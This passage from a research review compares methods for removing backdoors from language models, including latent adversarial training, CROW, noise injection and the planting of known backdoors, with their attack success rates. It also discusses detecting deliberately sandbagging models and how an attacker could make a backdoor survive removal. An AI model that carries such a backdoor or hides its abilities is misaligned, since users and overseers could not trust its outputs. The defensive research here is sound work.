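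However, the trigger still has an effect after DPO-LAT. For three of the triggers in the table, answers score 1.1 to 1.7 points lower with the trigger than without it. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the difference is 3.9 points, about half what it was before the repair. The rewards also can't be converted into an ASR, because an average reward of zero could mean that every answer is mediocre or that some are safe and others are very harmful.

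In a second condition, the defender also had a red team's approximate reconstructions of the triggers. DPO alone still left the reward negative in four of the five models. With LAT, the rewards ranged from 0.69 to 3.75, including 2.43 for "CalatheaOrnata". So LAT helps even when the defender has a rough idea of the trigger text.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe the payload as "vaguely known". The harmful answers in their training data came from the preference dataset, so the defender did not need examples of the triggered models' output, but did need to know that the payload was harmful compliance. They suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but their experiments do not establish that. A defender against the code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* would need pairs of secure and insecure programs, and a reason to suspect code.

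DPO-LAT usually reduced general ability only slightly compared with DPO, lowering MMLU accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model trained with reconstructed triggers, which scored 44.1% with DPO-LAT and 46.4% with DPO. The paper's summary nevertheless gives the loss as under one point. Each figure comes from a single model.

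None of these experiments compares targeted and untargeted LAT on the same backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues compared them only on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Untargeted LAT protected Llama-3-8B about as well as targeted LAT or slightly worse against most attacks, and much worse against two, but it harmed general performance less. If this carries over to backdoors, a defender who knows the payload would be better off using targeted LAT.

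### CROW

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) finds its perturbations using how hidden states change from layer to layer, rather than a bad answer or the loss on a good answer. In a clean Llama-2-7B, the hidden states at consecutive layers had similar directions whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. In a backdoored copy, the trigger disrupted this similarity, mostly in the early and middle layers. The clean model is a useful control because it shows that an unusual word alone doesn't cause the disruption. But this measurement covers only one attack with two payloads in one model.

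If $H_t^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, the consistency loss is the average of one minus the cosine similarity between consecutive layers, over $T$ tokens and $N$ layers:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1 - \cos\big(H_t^{(l)}, H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

Three consecutive similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, for example, give a loss of about 0.23. CROW computes this loss on a clean example and then makes a single change to the token embeddings $H^{(0)}$, which raises the loss:

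$$H^{(0)}_{\text{adv}} = H^{(0)} + \epsilon\, \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{H^{(0)}} L_{\text{cons}}\big).$$

Every number in the embeddings moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, which is 0.1 in the main experiments. CROW runs the perturbed embeddings through the model, computes the consistency loss again, and updates the weights to lower

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}.$$

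The first term is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed example, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of consistency relative to it.

The idea is that a trigger's effect has to grow as it passes through the layers. If each of 32 layers enlarged a small difference by 10%, the difference would end up about 21 times as large, but at 1% per layer it would end up only 1.4 times as large. Training the layers to change the hidden states less should therefore weaken the payload, whatever it is. It may also weaken ordinary computation, which also depends on layers changing the hidden states.

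Min and colleagues planted each backdoor with 500 poisoned instructions and repaired each model with 100 clean ones. Each repair took less than four minutes on one A100. They tested five trigger setups: "BadMagic" at a random position, "Discussing OpenAI" at the start, "Current year: 2024" at the start, any one of these three, and all three together. The backdoors made the model either give a negative answer, often beginning "You are stupid", or refuse a harmless request. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent before and after CROW.

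| Trigger | Llama 7B, insult | Llama 7B, refusal | Llama 13B, insult | Llama 13B, refusal | Mistral 7B, insult | Mistral 7B, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 65.0 → 0.5 | 94.5 → 19.6 | 74.5 → 2.7 | 91.5 → 2.5 | 92.3 → 1.0 | 92.1 → 2.5 |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 13.8 → 0 | 99.0 → 0.5 | 81.7 → 0.8 | 90.9 → 0 | 72.7 → 0.9 | 92.4 → 0.6 |
| "Current year: 2024" | 5.1 → 0 | 54.9 → 0.6 | 13.2 → 0 | 92.7 → 0 | 9.3 → 0 | 58.3 → 0.6 |
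| Any one of the three | 18.6 → 0 | 89.9 → 0.5 | 28.1 → 4.6 | 93.3 → 7.5 | 12.1 → 0 | 95.9 → 4.3 |
| All three together | 63.3 → 2.1 | 82.2 → 2.4 | 88.7 → 2.3 | 82.2 → 25.0 | 80.2 → 7.2 | 87.8 → 0.6 |

CROW reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 63% to 0.9% and from 73% to 3.0% in two CodeLlama models that inserted a line of unwanted code when triggered. It also worked when the trigger was a topic, Joe Biden, instead of a fixed string, reducing the ASR from 38% to 0.6% in one such backdoor and from 89% to 3.5% in another. Min and colleagues say that CROW consistently brings the ASR below 5%, but four results in the table are above that. Some of the other results are weak evidence that CROW works, because the backdoor rarely succeeded even before CROW was applied.

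Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples left the refusal backdoors with an average ASR of 63% to 78%, so the clean examples alone don't explain CROW's success against them. CROW's developers reported all of these figures, though other researchers have since tested it alongside competing methods.

Utility looks different depending on the comparison. The table gives average first-turn scores on MT-Bench, with the range across the five triggers for CROW.

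| Model and payload | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, insult | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 (3.68–3.89) |
| Llama 7B, refusal | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 (3.89–4.37) |
| Llama 13B, insult | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 (4.49–4.84) |
| Llama 13B, refusal | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 (4.35–4.81) |
| Mistral 7B, insult | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 (3.59–4.30) |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 (4.18–4.80) |

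In every row, CROW scored 0.2 to 1.5 points lower on helpfulness than ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean examples. Min and colleagues conclude that CROW preserves helpfulness because its scores are often above those of the backdoored models. But the insult backdoors had damaged those models, and the clean examples repaired some of the damage, so the difference from ordinary fine-tuning is a better estimate of how much the consistency loss lowers helpfulness.

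To measure the perturbation's contribution, the researchers also trained with the consistency loss on unperturbed examples. For the insult payload this worked almost as well, with an ASR of at most 3.2% on the three triggers they tested. The perturbation mattered more for refusals. Removing it from the full method raised the ASR from 20% to 49% for "BadMagic", from 2% to 19% for all three triggers together, and from 0.5% to 13% for "Discussing OpenAI".

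CROW's loss contains neither the trigger nor the payload, so it requires less knowledge of the backdoor than targeted LAT or BEEAR. But Min and colleagues chose $\alpha$ according to the payload, using 5.5 for insults and code and 11 for refusals. They report that increasing $\alpha$ by 1 brings the 19.6% result below 3%, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't have seen that the first value was too low.

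CROW's effect isn't limited to backdoors. In a clean Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reduced the success of optimised jailbreak prompts from 63% to 29% at $\alpha = 11$. A fall in a backdoor's attack success rate therefore doesn't show that CROW acted on the backdoor's own mechanism.

### Random noise

Perturbing hidden states with random noise would be simpler because it needs no search, but the noise spreads over thousands of dimensions. Suppose that compliance with a harmful request requires a shift of 3 along one direction in a hidden state with 4,096 numbers. A gradient-based search can put the whole perturbation into that direction, so a bound of 3 on its length is enough. A random perturbation of length 3 typically moves the state along that direction by only $3/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.05. To move it by 3, the noise would need a length of around 192, and almost all of it would disturb the state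 in other directions.

A search also needs a gradient that leads towards the backdoor. If the model's output barely changes until the shift is nearly large enough, gradient steps may miss the backdoor. And if many different directions activate the backdoor, random noise is more likely to find one than this calculation suggests. In the experiments by Casper and colleagues, LAT usually gave better trade-offs than random perturbations of the same length, which supports the argument but doesn't show that it always holds. Min and colleagues compared their perturbation with no perturbation, not with random noise, so their results don't show whether the direction matters in CROW.

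More recent work on noise mostly concerns password-locked models, which perform badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) uses noise to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Noise should almost never improve a model that is already doing its best, but it can improve a sandbagging model by disrupting whatever makes it perform badly. According to *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, an Alignment Forum post, adding noise to the weights partly unlocked password-locked models. In the post's own experiment, which sampled answers and trained the model on a selection of them, noise was "surprisingly ineffective".

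*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adapted the technique by adding randomly initialised LoRA corrections to the weights and gradually increasing their strength. It applied this to two password-locked models and to unlocked versions of the same models. The score was the best accuracy across all noise levels and random seeds, divided by the average accuracy without noise. The unlocked versions are an important control because the best of many noisy runs can beat the average by luck, even if the model has no hidden capability.

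Noise can probably unlock a password-locked model more easily than it can activate a backdoor. The locked model underperforms by default, so noise only has to disrupt that behaviour, whereas noise would have to imitate the trigger to activate the "velquist" backdoor, which is inactive by default. A model that starts complying under noise may have lost its ability to refuse, rather than had a backdoor activated. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) reports that adding noise to the hidden states of ordinary open-weight models weakens their safety training.

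Informal evidence suggests that a search also does better on password-locked models. In a comment on *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a reader reports that optimised vectors tend to find the most prominent concept in a set of prompts. They produced jailbreaks for harmful instructions and increased the ability of password-locked models. The comment gives no figures.

### Choosing the bound

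In the two-coordinate example used for BEEAR, "velquist" shifts a harmful request from (1, 0) to (1, 3), and the model complies when the second coordinate exceeds 2. A perturbation with a bound of 1 can't move the request past that threshold, so it can't activate the backdoor. The search may still find perturbations that make compliance slightly more likely, and training will correct for those, but the model can pass every such test while "velquist" still works. Training could even sharpen the threshold instead of removing the backdoor, as adversarial training on near misses like "velquest" can. This might explain some of the runs in which Casper and colleagues strengthened the backdoors, although they didn't test this explanation.

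A bound of 3 reaches the trigger's state, but it may also reach the states of ordinary prompts. If harmless requests produce (−1, 0), a perturbation of length 2 turns the state of a harmful request into that of a harmless one. Training the model to refuse in this state would make it refuse harmless requests, but the ordinary training examples train it to answer them, and it can't do both. In this example, every bound large enough to activate the backdoor is also large enough to cause this conflict, so the defender has to accept some loss of utility or leave the backdoor in place.

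A better measure of distance might reduce the conflict. Some numbers in a hidden state vary much more between prompts than others, so the same change can be trivial for one number and extreme for another. Casper and colleagues tried a bound that allows larger changes where the hidden states vary more, but found no clear difference. They also kept the perturbed values within the range seen in the current batch, to avoid states the model would never reach. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a similar rescaling when they trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books. With the rescaling, the model forgot less but also lost less general ability.

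In CROW's experiments on CodeLlama-7B, changing the perturbation bound $\epsilon$ had little effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 lowered the ASR from 0.9% to zero and the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.83. But ordinary fine-tuning had already reduced this backdoor's ASR to 3.1%, so the test provides little evidence about backdoors that are harder to remove. Doubling the consistency loss weight $\alpha$ from 5.5 to 11 reduced utility more, lowering the MT-Bench score to 3.23.

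Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it. Methods also differ in which layers they perturb. Casper and colleagues got their best results in early layers, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spread across the model, and CROW perturbs the embeddings. A defender can detect that perturbations are too large by testing the model on ordinary tasks, but can't confirm that they are large enough without a trigger to test.

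## Experiments that plant a known backdoor and remove it

Some researchers plant their own backdoor in the suspect model so that they have a known trigger to test. They train the model to misbehave when the prompt contains a word they choose, such as "ombrafel", and then train it to behave normally when the word appears. If "ombrafel" and the attacker's trigger, "velquist", depend on the same part of the model, the second round of training may disable both.

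The planted trigger is ordinary text, so the model processes it from the first layer onwards, just as it does the attacker's trigger, "velquist". The defender doesn't have to choose a layer or a bound, and can measure whether the planted backdoor has stopped working. But removing it doesn't guarantee that "velquist" has stopped working too.

The two-coordinate example used for BEEAR shows why. Training the model to comply with "ombrafel" can make that word raise the same coordinate as "velquist", for example by 2.5. Training could then remove the planted backdoor by lowering the weight on that coordinate, which would disable both words, as it did with BEEAR's stand-in. But training could also leave the weight alone and make "ombrafel" raise the coordinate by only 1, which is below the threshold for compliance. That would remove the planted backdoor but leave "velquist" working as before.

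### Replacing the payload with a harmless sentence

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, ACL conference, July 2026) presents Locphylax, a method that requires clean examples but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. The defender plants two triggers of their own, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", by training the model to answer "What can I say" to both.

During planting, an additional clustering loss pulls the hidden states of prompts with either trigger together in the last layer. Write $h_i$ for the final-layer hidden state of prompt $i$, $I_1$ and $I_2$ for the sets of prompts with each trigger, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the average hidden states of these sets. The clustering loss is

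$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i \in I_k} \lVert h_i - \mu_k \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|I_1|}\sum_{i \in I_1} \lVert h_i - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|I_2|}\sum_{j \in I_2} \lVert h_j - \mu_1 \rVert^2.$$

The sum over $k$ makes each set more compact, and the other two terms move the sets towards each other. Locphylax multiplies this clustering loss by a power of ten to bring it to the same order of magnitude as the ordinary training loss. For example, if the ordinary loss starts at 3 and the clustering loss at 400, the factor is 0.01.

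The defender then uses recovery fine-tuning to train the model to answer correctly on both clean prompts and prompts with the planted triggers.

Lin and colleagues developed the method after planting these triggers in a Qwen2.5-7B model that already had a backdoor. They plotted the hidden states with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane and is meant to keep close neighbours together. The hidden states for the old and new triggers formed complicated, varied patterns in the middle layers but a single cluster in the last layer.

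Lin and colleagues attribute this to overwriting. In one Llama-3-8B model, the attacker's trigger made the model start its answers with "Aha". After the known backdoor was planted, the attacker's trigger produced "What can I say?" instead, although no planting example had contained that trigger. After recovery fine-tuning, the model gave the plain correct answer. The clustering loss is meant to make this overwriting more complete.

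The main experiments used models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with "Aha" as the attacker's payload. The attacker's trigger was a nonsense word, a short phrase or a passage of Shakespeare. The table compares ASR after Locphylax with ASR after ordinary SFT on clean examples.

| Model | Trigger | Before | Ordinary SFT | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Word | 90.20% | 1.60% | 0.64% |
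| Mistral 7B | Phrase | 96.60% | 22.80% | 9.20% |
| Mistral 7B | Passage | 100% | 100% | 7.80% |
| Llama 3 8B | Word | 88.44% | 78.61% | 7.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | Phrase | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Passage | 94.50% | 92.25% | 1.25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Word | 98.00% | 86.00% | 8.25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Phrase | 100% | 84.73% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Passage | 100% | 98.00% | 5.00% |

The average ASR was 4.41% after Locphylax and 74% after ordinary SFT, so clean examples alone explain little of the effect except in Mistral. Average accuracy on untriggered reviews rose slightly in all three models. The advantage of 28 to 69 points over existing methods claimed in the abstract leaves out the closest competitor, Fine-Mixing, which blends in weights from a clean model. Fine-Mixing left an average ASR of about 18.5%, 14 points higher than Locphylax.

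Replacing "Aha" with "What can I say" is probably an easy case, since both are short, fixed phrases at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues also tested backdoors that attackers had planted through human feedback or weight editing, and reported final rates of 0% to 8.25%. In another test, the triggered model first refused a harmful request and then complied with it. Locphylax reduced the ASR from 96% to zero in Mistral and from 100% to zero in Qwen, but with only 26 samples. Ordinary SFT reduced it to 8% in Qwen. Locphylax was less successful when the trigger was a sentence pattern, leaving an ASR of 23% in Llama 3 8B.

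### Planting the payload the attacker probably chose

Iwahana and colleagues give the planted backdoor the same payload as the unknown one, which in their main experiments is compliance with harmful requests. To plant the backdoor, the defender trains the model on 200 harmful requests containing "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and 200 without the word, paired with refusals. The refusals are included because fine-tuning would otherwise weaken the model's safety training in general. To remove the planted backdoor, the defender trains the model on 200 requests containing "BadMagic", paired with refusals. The whole procedure takes less than nine minutes on a single graphics chip.

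This procedure is for a defender who receives a finished model. A defender who controls the original fine-tuning can instead mix the planted examples into the training data, so the model learns the planted and unknown backdoors in the same run.

The method depends on the two backdoors working in similar ways inside the model. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues put pairs of backdoors into models in a single training run and compared the shifts their triggers caused, averaged over 50 prompts. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two nonsense strings or two literary styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a string and a style. The similarity varied more in the early layers, where the model presumably still has to recognise each trigger separately.

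Two backdoors with the same payload produce similar answers, which alone could make their shifts similar. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues examined four of the 99 test prompts, on which the two triggers produced clearly different answers (in one case, one was prose and the other code). The shifts were still similar in the later layers. They also compared the triggers with an optimised jailbreak string, which needs no backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three strings produced nearly the same answer, the two triggers' shifts resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak's.

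These checks make it less likely that the answers explain all the similarity, but the checks use very few prompts. It is also unclear whether the result applies to a downloaded model. The tested models learned both backdoors together from similar examples, which could encourage a shared mechanism. A downloaded model would have learned the attacker's backdoor earlier, and Iwahana and colleagues don't report shifts for that case.

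They did test removal in that case. The table gives the ASR of the unknown backdoor before planting and after removal.

| Unknown trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% → 1.01% | 84.85% → 1.01% | 77.78% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% → 7.07% | 87.88% → 3.03% | 86.87% → 1.01% |
| Sentence pattern | 77.78% → 2.02% | 74.75% → 1.01% | 54.55% → 0% |

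When the model had learned both backdoors in one run, the attack success rate never exceeded about 3% after removal. Damage to the model's writing can't explain the low rates, because garbled answers count as compliance here. The models didn't refuse everything either, since helpfulness scores rose slightly in Llama. In Mistral they fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points out of ten, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of "no substantial degradation".

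Training on refusals without a planted trigger left ASRs of 58%, 88% and 24% in the three Llama models, so the planting procedure adds a great deal. But this comparison doesn't show whether the planting itself is necessary, because the defender could skip it and still train on refusals with "BadMagic" in the prompts. Before any planting, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor complied with 33% of harmful requests when the prompt contained "BadMagic", compared with 5% without an unusual word. The attacker's backdoor therefore responded somewhat to a different nonsense word, and training on refusals with that word in the prompts could have weakened it directly. This explanation is less likely for the style and sentence-pattern backdoors in Llama, where the compliance rates with "BadMagic" before planting were only 9% and 5%.

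Iwahana and colleagues also repeated the experiments with Biblical style as the planted trigger. Before they planted it, the three Llama models, including those with backdoors triggered by a string or a sentence pattern, already failed to refuse 82% to 86% of harmful requests in this style. Rewriting a request this way seems to get past refusals, or to produce garbled answers, even without a matching backdoor. Some of the 92.93% ASR for Shakespearean style may also come from the wording rather than the backdoor. If so, the repair partly strengthened refusals of oddly worded requests, which is useful but isn't backdoor removal.

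The method also worked on other payloads when the planted and unknown backdoors shared the same payload. Removing a backdoor that caused wrong answers to school maths problems raised Llama's accuracy on triggered problems from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to its 72.0% without the trigger. In Mistral, accuracy on triggered problems rose from 0.5% to 46.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ones fell from 53.5% to 45.5%. Using one planted backdoor also reduced three unknown ones to 4% or less at the same time. The method worked in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights too. Each of these results comes from a single run.

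### Removing one backdoor out of eight

Bouger and colleagues put eight backdoors with different payloads into the same model and studied how removing one affected the others. They used six base models with 1 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Base models continue a text instead of answering as a chatbot.

The payloads came in four pairs: continuing in French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing in capitals or lower case, and producing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger consisted of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. The researchers trained the models on web text for 50 steps, with each backdoor in 1% of the examples. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from pretraining, so they received only the other six.

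The researchers then made eight copies of each model and trained each copy for 20 steps to ignore one trigger. They inserted this trigger into 1% of the training texts and kept the original continuation. They also trained a control copy on web text without triggers. The backdoors kept working in the control copy of Llama-3.1-8B, so further training on clean text doesn't explain the effects of the removals.

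In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, capitals or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Most such effects worked in both directions. In every model, however, removing other backdoors hardly affected the fixed-sentence ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of the two fixed-sentence backdoors didn't reliably suppress the other, although removing either weakened some backdoors of other types. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change in how the model writes.

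In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other, even though the model had learned both during pretraining. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added after pretraining, also weakened the two language backdoors. This second result most closely resembles a defender's situation, because the lower-case backdoor was newer than the other two and had a different payload.

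Removal did little damage to general ability. In five of the six models, MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of the backdoored model's. Planting the backdoors sometimes did more damage, lowering Qwen3-8B's score from 74.7% to 70.0%. Bouger and colleagues attribute this drop to the further pretraining on web text rather than to the backdoors, but a defender who planted backdoors this way would still lose that accuracy.

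To explain why some removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). It compares how much two removals change each attention head and MLP. Suppose that $b$ is the French backdoor and $b'$ is the backdoor the defender removed. For each component $c$, let $\bar d_b(c)$ be the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between its outputs before and after the removal of $b$, and define $\bar d_{b'}(c)$ in the same way for the removal of $b'$. Both averages use prompts with the French trigger. Then

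$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_c \big|\bar d_{b'}(c) - \bar d_b(c)\big|.$$

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor directly changes them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, its distance from the French removal is 0.2. If removing the "BOB" backdoor changes them by 0, 0.4 and 0.1, its distance is 1.1. Under the hypothesis, the German removal should suppress the French backdoor better than the "BOB" removal does, because its effects are closer to those of removing the French backdoor directly.

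Bouger and colleagues' measurements agree with this. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR, which is 1 when both put the cases in the same order, was 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models across all backdoors and training steps. The ASR usually stayed high until CASD fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

However, the correlation may not show why removals transfer. If removing the German backdoor stops the French trigger from working, the model will process French-triggered prompts more like ordinary text, just as it would if the French backdoor had been removed directly. A small CASD could therefore be a result of successful transfer instead of its cause. The data also include many steps from the same training runs, so the points aren't independent. Because CASD compares only the sizes of changes, two removals that changed a component equally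 but in opposite directions would count as identical. A defender also can't use CASD to check for an unknown backdoor, since calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

### Planting ordinary data or a permanent trigger

In *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026), the defender plants ordinary facts instead of a trigger. The defender trains the suspect model on science questions and then makes it unlearn them, while continuing to train it on a separate set of trivia questions. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues claim that unlearning the science questions also removes older backdoors.

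Rachapudi and colleagues tried two ways of unlearning. Gradient ascent changes the weights to make the science answers less likely. The other method turns the hidden states of the science examples around. If $h_0$ is the average last-layer state of these examples at the start of unlearning and $h$ is the current one, it minimises

$$L_{\text{rotate}} = 1 - \cos(h, -h_0),$$

which is smallest when $h$ points in the opposite direction to $h_0$. Rotation reduced the ASR from between 93% and 99% to about 1% in three models, and gradient ascent reduced it to between 1% and 2%. Rotation also preserved watermarks, the hidden signatures that owners put into a model to prove that it is theirs, while gradient ascent destroyed them.

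These results need independent confirmation. The experiments lack a control that trains only on the trivia questions, so the planted facts may not be responsible for the effect. Two of the models are listed with about 1 billion weights in the description of the experiments, but with 7 and 8 billion in the results table. In another table, the ASR and accuracy before repair for three types of trigger are identical to averages in *Backdoor Collapse* for different triggers and another task. When Rachapudi and colleagues ran Locphylax on their own backdoors, it left an ASR of 13% to 27%, well above the 4.41% that Lin and colleagues reported. Differences in the payloads, which included hate speech and misinformation, could explain this gap, but the other discrepancies make the comparison hard to rely on.

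*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents Poison-to-Poison, a method for defenders who control the fine-tuning data. It keeps the planted trigger permanently. The defender adds a harmless trigger to 20% to 30% of the training examples and gives these examples new labels, such as "A" for negative and "B" for positive in a sentiment classifier. Once the model is in use, software adds the harmless trigger to every input and translates the new labels back. For text generation, the answers begin with an additional prefix.

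In sentiment classifiers based on Qwen3-8B, Poison-to-Poison reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.33% for one attack and 13.82% for another. But the method overrides the attacker's backdoor and has not been shown to remove it. The attacker's trigger might work again on any input without the harmless trigger, so users would have to keep adding the harmless trigger to every input.

### Overwriting or shared machinery

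Lin and colleagues think that planting a known backdoor replaces the unknown backdoor's payload. If so, the old trigger should produce the planted answer as soon as planting is complete. Iwahana and colleagues think that backdoors with the same payload already share some of the same mechanisms. In that case, the old trigger could keep producing the old payload until the defender removes the planted backdoor.

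Overwriting, which Lin and colleagues' examples show, explains only part of the repair. After planting, "velquist" might produce the planted sentence, "What can I say". Recovery fine-tuning would then teach the model to answer the planted triggers normally, but "velquist" would still produce the planted sentence unless this training carried over to it. So "velquist" and the planted triggers must share some machinery by that stage, though planting may have created the overlap.

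An attention experiment offers some support for this. Lin and colleagues disrupted one attention head at a time in a model with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". Before they planted the known backdoor, disrupting heads in layers 5 and 11 reduced the ASR most, by 97%. Afterward, disrupting heads in layers 4, 6 and 7 reduced it most, by 85% to 96%, while the reductions from layers 5 and 11 fell to about 20%. The old trigger may have started to work through the new backdoor's layers. But Lin and colleagues don't specify whether the ASR after planting counts harmful answers or the planted sentence, which matters if planting had already replaced the harmful answers.

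Overwriting can also make a partial repair look complete. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that gradient ascent may make a trigger produce a different wrong label instead of removing its influence. Likewise, if a model responds to the attacker's trigger with "What can I say" instead of "Aha", its ASR for "Aha" is zero, but it still has a backdoor. Ruling this out would require measuring accuracy on prompts with the trigger, but Lin and colleagues report accuracy only on prompts without it.

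The main experiments by Iwahana and colleagues can't test for overwriting because the planted and unknown payloads are the same. If "velquist" still produces compliance after planting, either backdoor could be responsible. Another of their results suggests that planting can also weaken an old backdoor without replacing its payload. In Mistral, planting a backdoor with the insult "You are stupid" reduced the ASR of an older backdoor with the same insult from 96% to 32%, before any removal. The planting data may have made the model forget part of the older backdoor.

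Overwriting doesn't explain the results of Bouger and colleagues either. Apart from the Gaperon language backdoors, the models learned their backdoors together, and each removal taught the model to continue the original text, not to produce a replacement payload. Shared machinery is a more plausible explanation, but it would have to support payloads as different as French and lower-case text.

Another possibility is that the models learned to ignore unusual words. Each of the eight triggers consisted of three rare words in the middle of ordinary text, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the transfer. The control copy doesn't rule this out, because its training text contained no such words. The fixed-sentence backdoors survived, so the models didn't learn to ignore every trigger of this form, though the fixed sentences may just have been harder to suppress.

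To test whether the trigger's form matters, the researchers replaced the three-word trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Bouger and colleagues attribute the limited transfer to having chosen two backdoors that influence each other less than some other pairs do, so the result is weak evidence for either explanation.

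### Whether removal transfers between payloads

Lin and colleagues claim that a defender can plant any convenient backdoor without guessing what the attacker wanted, which requires removal to transfer between payloads. Iwahana and colleagues tested this by planting a backdoor that produced the insult "You are stupid" in models whose unknown backdoor made them comply with harmful requests. Removing the planted backdoor reduced the unknown backdoor's ASR only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and the unknown backdoor's ASR rose from 83% to 84% in Mistral. The planted backdoor's own ASR fell to 2% or less in all three models, so a defender who checked only the planted trigger would have considered the repair a success.

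Iwahana and colleagues conclude that backdoors with different payloads may share few internal mechanisms. That conclusion is reasonable for Mistral, but the 34-point drop in Qwen suggests some overlap or forgetting.

The experiment also changed the removal data along with the payload. When the planted backdoor produces harmful compliance, the removal data pairs harmful requests with refusals, which trains the model directly against the attacker's payload. When the planted backdoor produces an insult, the removal data pairs harmless instructions with normal answers. The weaker result could therefore come from the lack of refusals in the removal data, regardless of which mechanisms the two backdoors use.

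The experiment also doesn't refute Locphylax, because the models learned the insult and the unknown backdoor in the same training run. The training data kept reinforcing harmful compliance after the unknown trigger, so the insult had little opportunity to overwrite it. Locphylax plants its triggers later, without the attacker's examples, and adds the clustering loss. A fair test would plant the insult in a model already trained with the unknown backdoor.

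The table summarises the results by whether the planted or removed backdoor resembled the other one in its trigger and its payload.

| Trigger form | Same payload | Different payload |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Iwahana and colleagues: 83.84% → 1.01% in Llama | Iwahana and colleagues: little or partial transfer; Bouger and colleagues: transfer between some payloads, but hardly any to fixed sentences; *Backdoor Collapse*: 4.41% left on average |
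| Different | Iwahana and colleagues: 92.93% → 7.07% for style, 77.78% → 2.02% for sentence pattern in Llama | Bouger and colleagues: little transfer one way, more the other; *Backdoor Collapse*: 23% left for a sentence pattern |

Planting and removing a known backdoor has reliably removed the unknown one when both had the same payload, even if their triggers were of different kinds. Results conflict when the payloads differ. *Backdoor Collapse* reports the best results, but mostly for a fixed phrase that another fixed phrase could replace. Bouger and colleagues found fixed sentences the hardest payloads to affect, but their models never learned a replacement sentence. This difference would be expected if much of Locphylax's success comes from overwriting one phrase with another.

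Several experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could plant the insult in a model that already had the "velquist" backdoor and count how often "velquist" produced the insult before removing anything. A high rate would support overwriting. If the rate stayed near zero but removing the insult still disabled "velquist", shared machinery would be more likely. Researchers could also skip the planting and train on unusual words followed by normal answers. If "velquist" stopped working just as often, the planted backdoor would be unnecessary. To separate the effect of shared machinery from that of the training data, they could add the same refusals to the removal data for both kinds of planted payload.

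These experiments wouldn't show whether the methods work against an attacker who expects them. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test such an attacker. They argue that adapting would be difficult because the attacker doesn't control the removal procedure, but acknowledge that someone might design a backdoor with an unusual shift. Bouger and colleagues raise a similar possibility but don't test it. Lin and colleagues describe one of their attacks as adaptive, but it only delays the harmful answer until after a refusal and isn't designed to prevent overwriting. Since the methods are public, an attacker could plant and remove practice backdoors before releasing the model, and keep training until the "velquist" backdoor survived removal.

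## Experiments that prune, merge or edit weights

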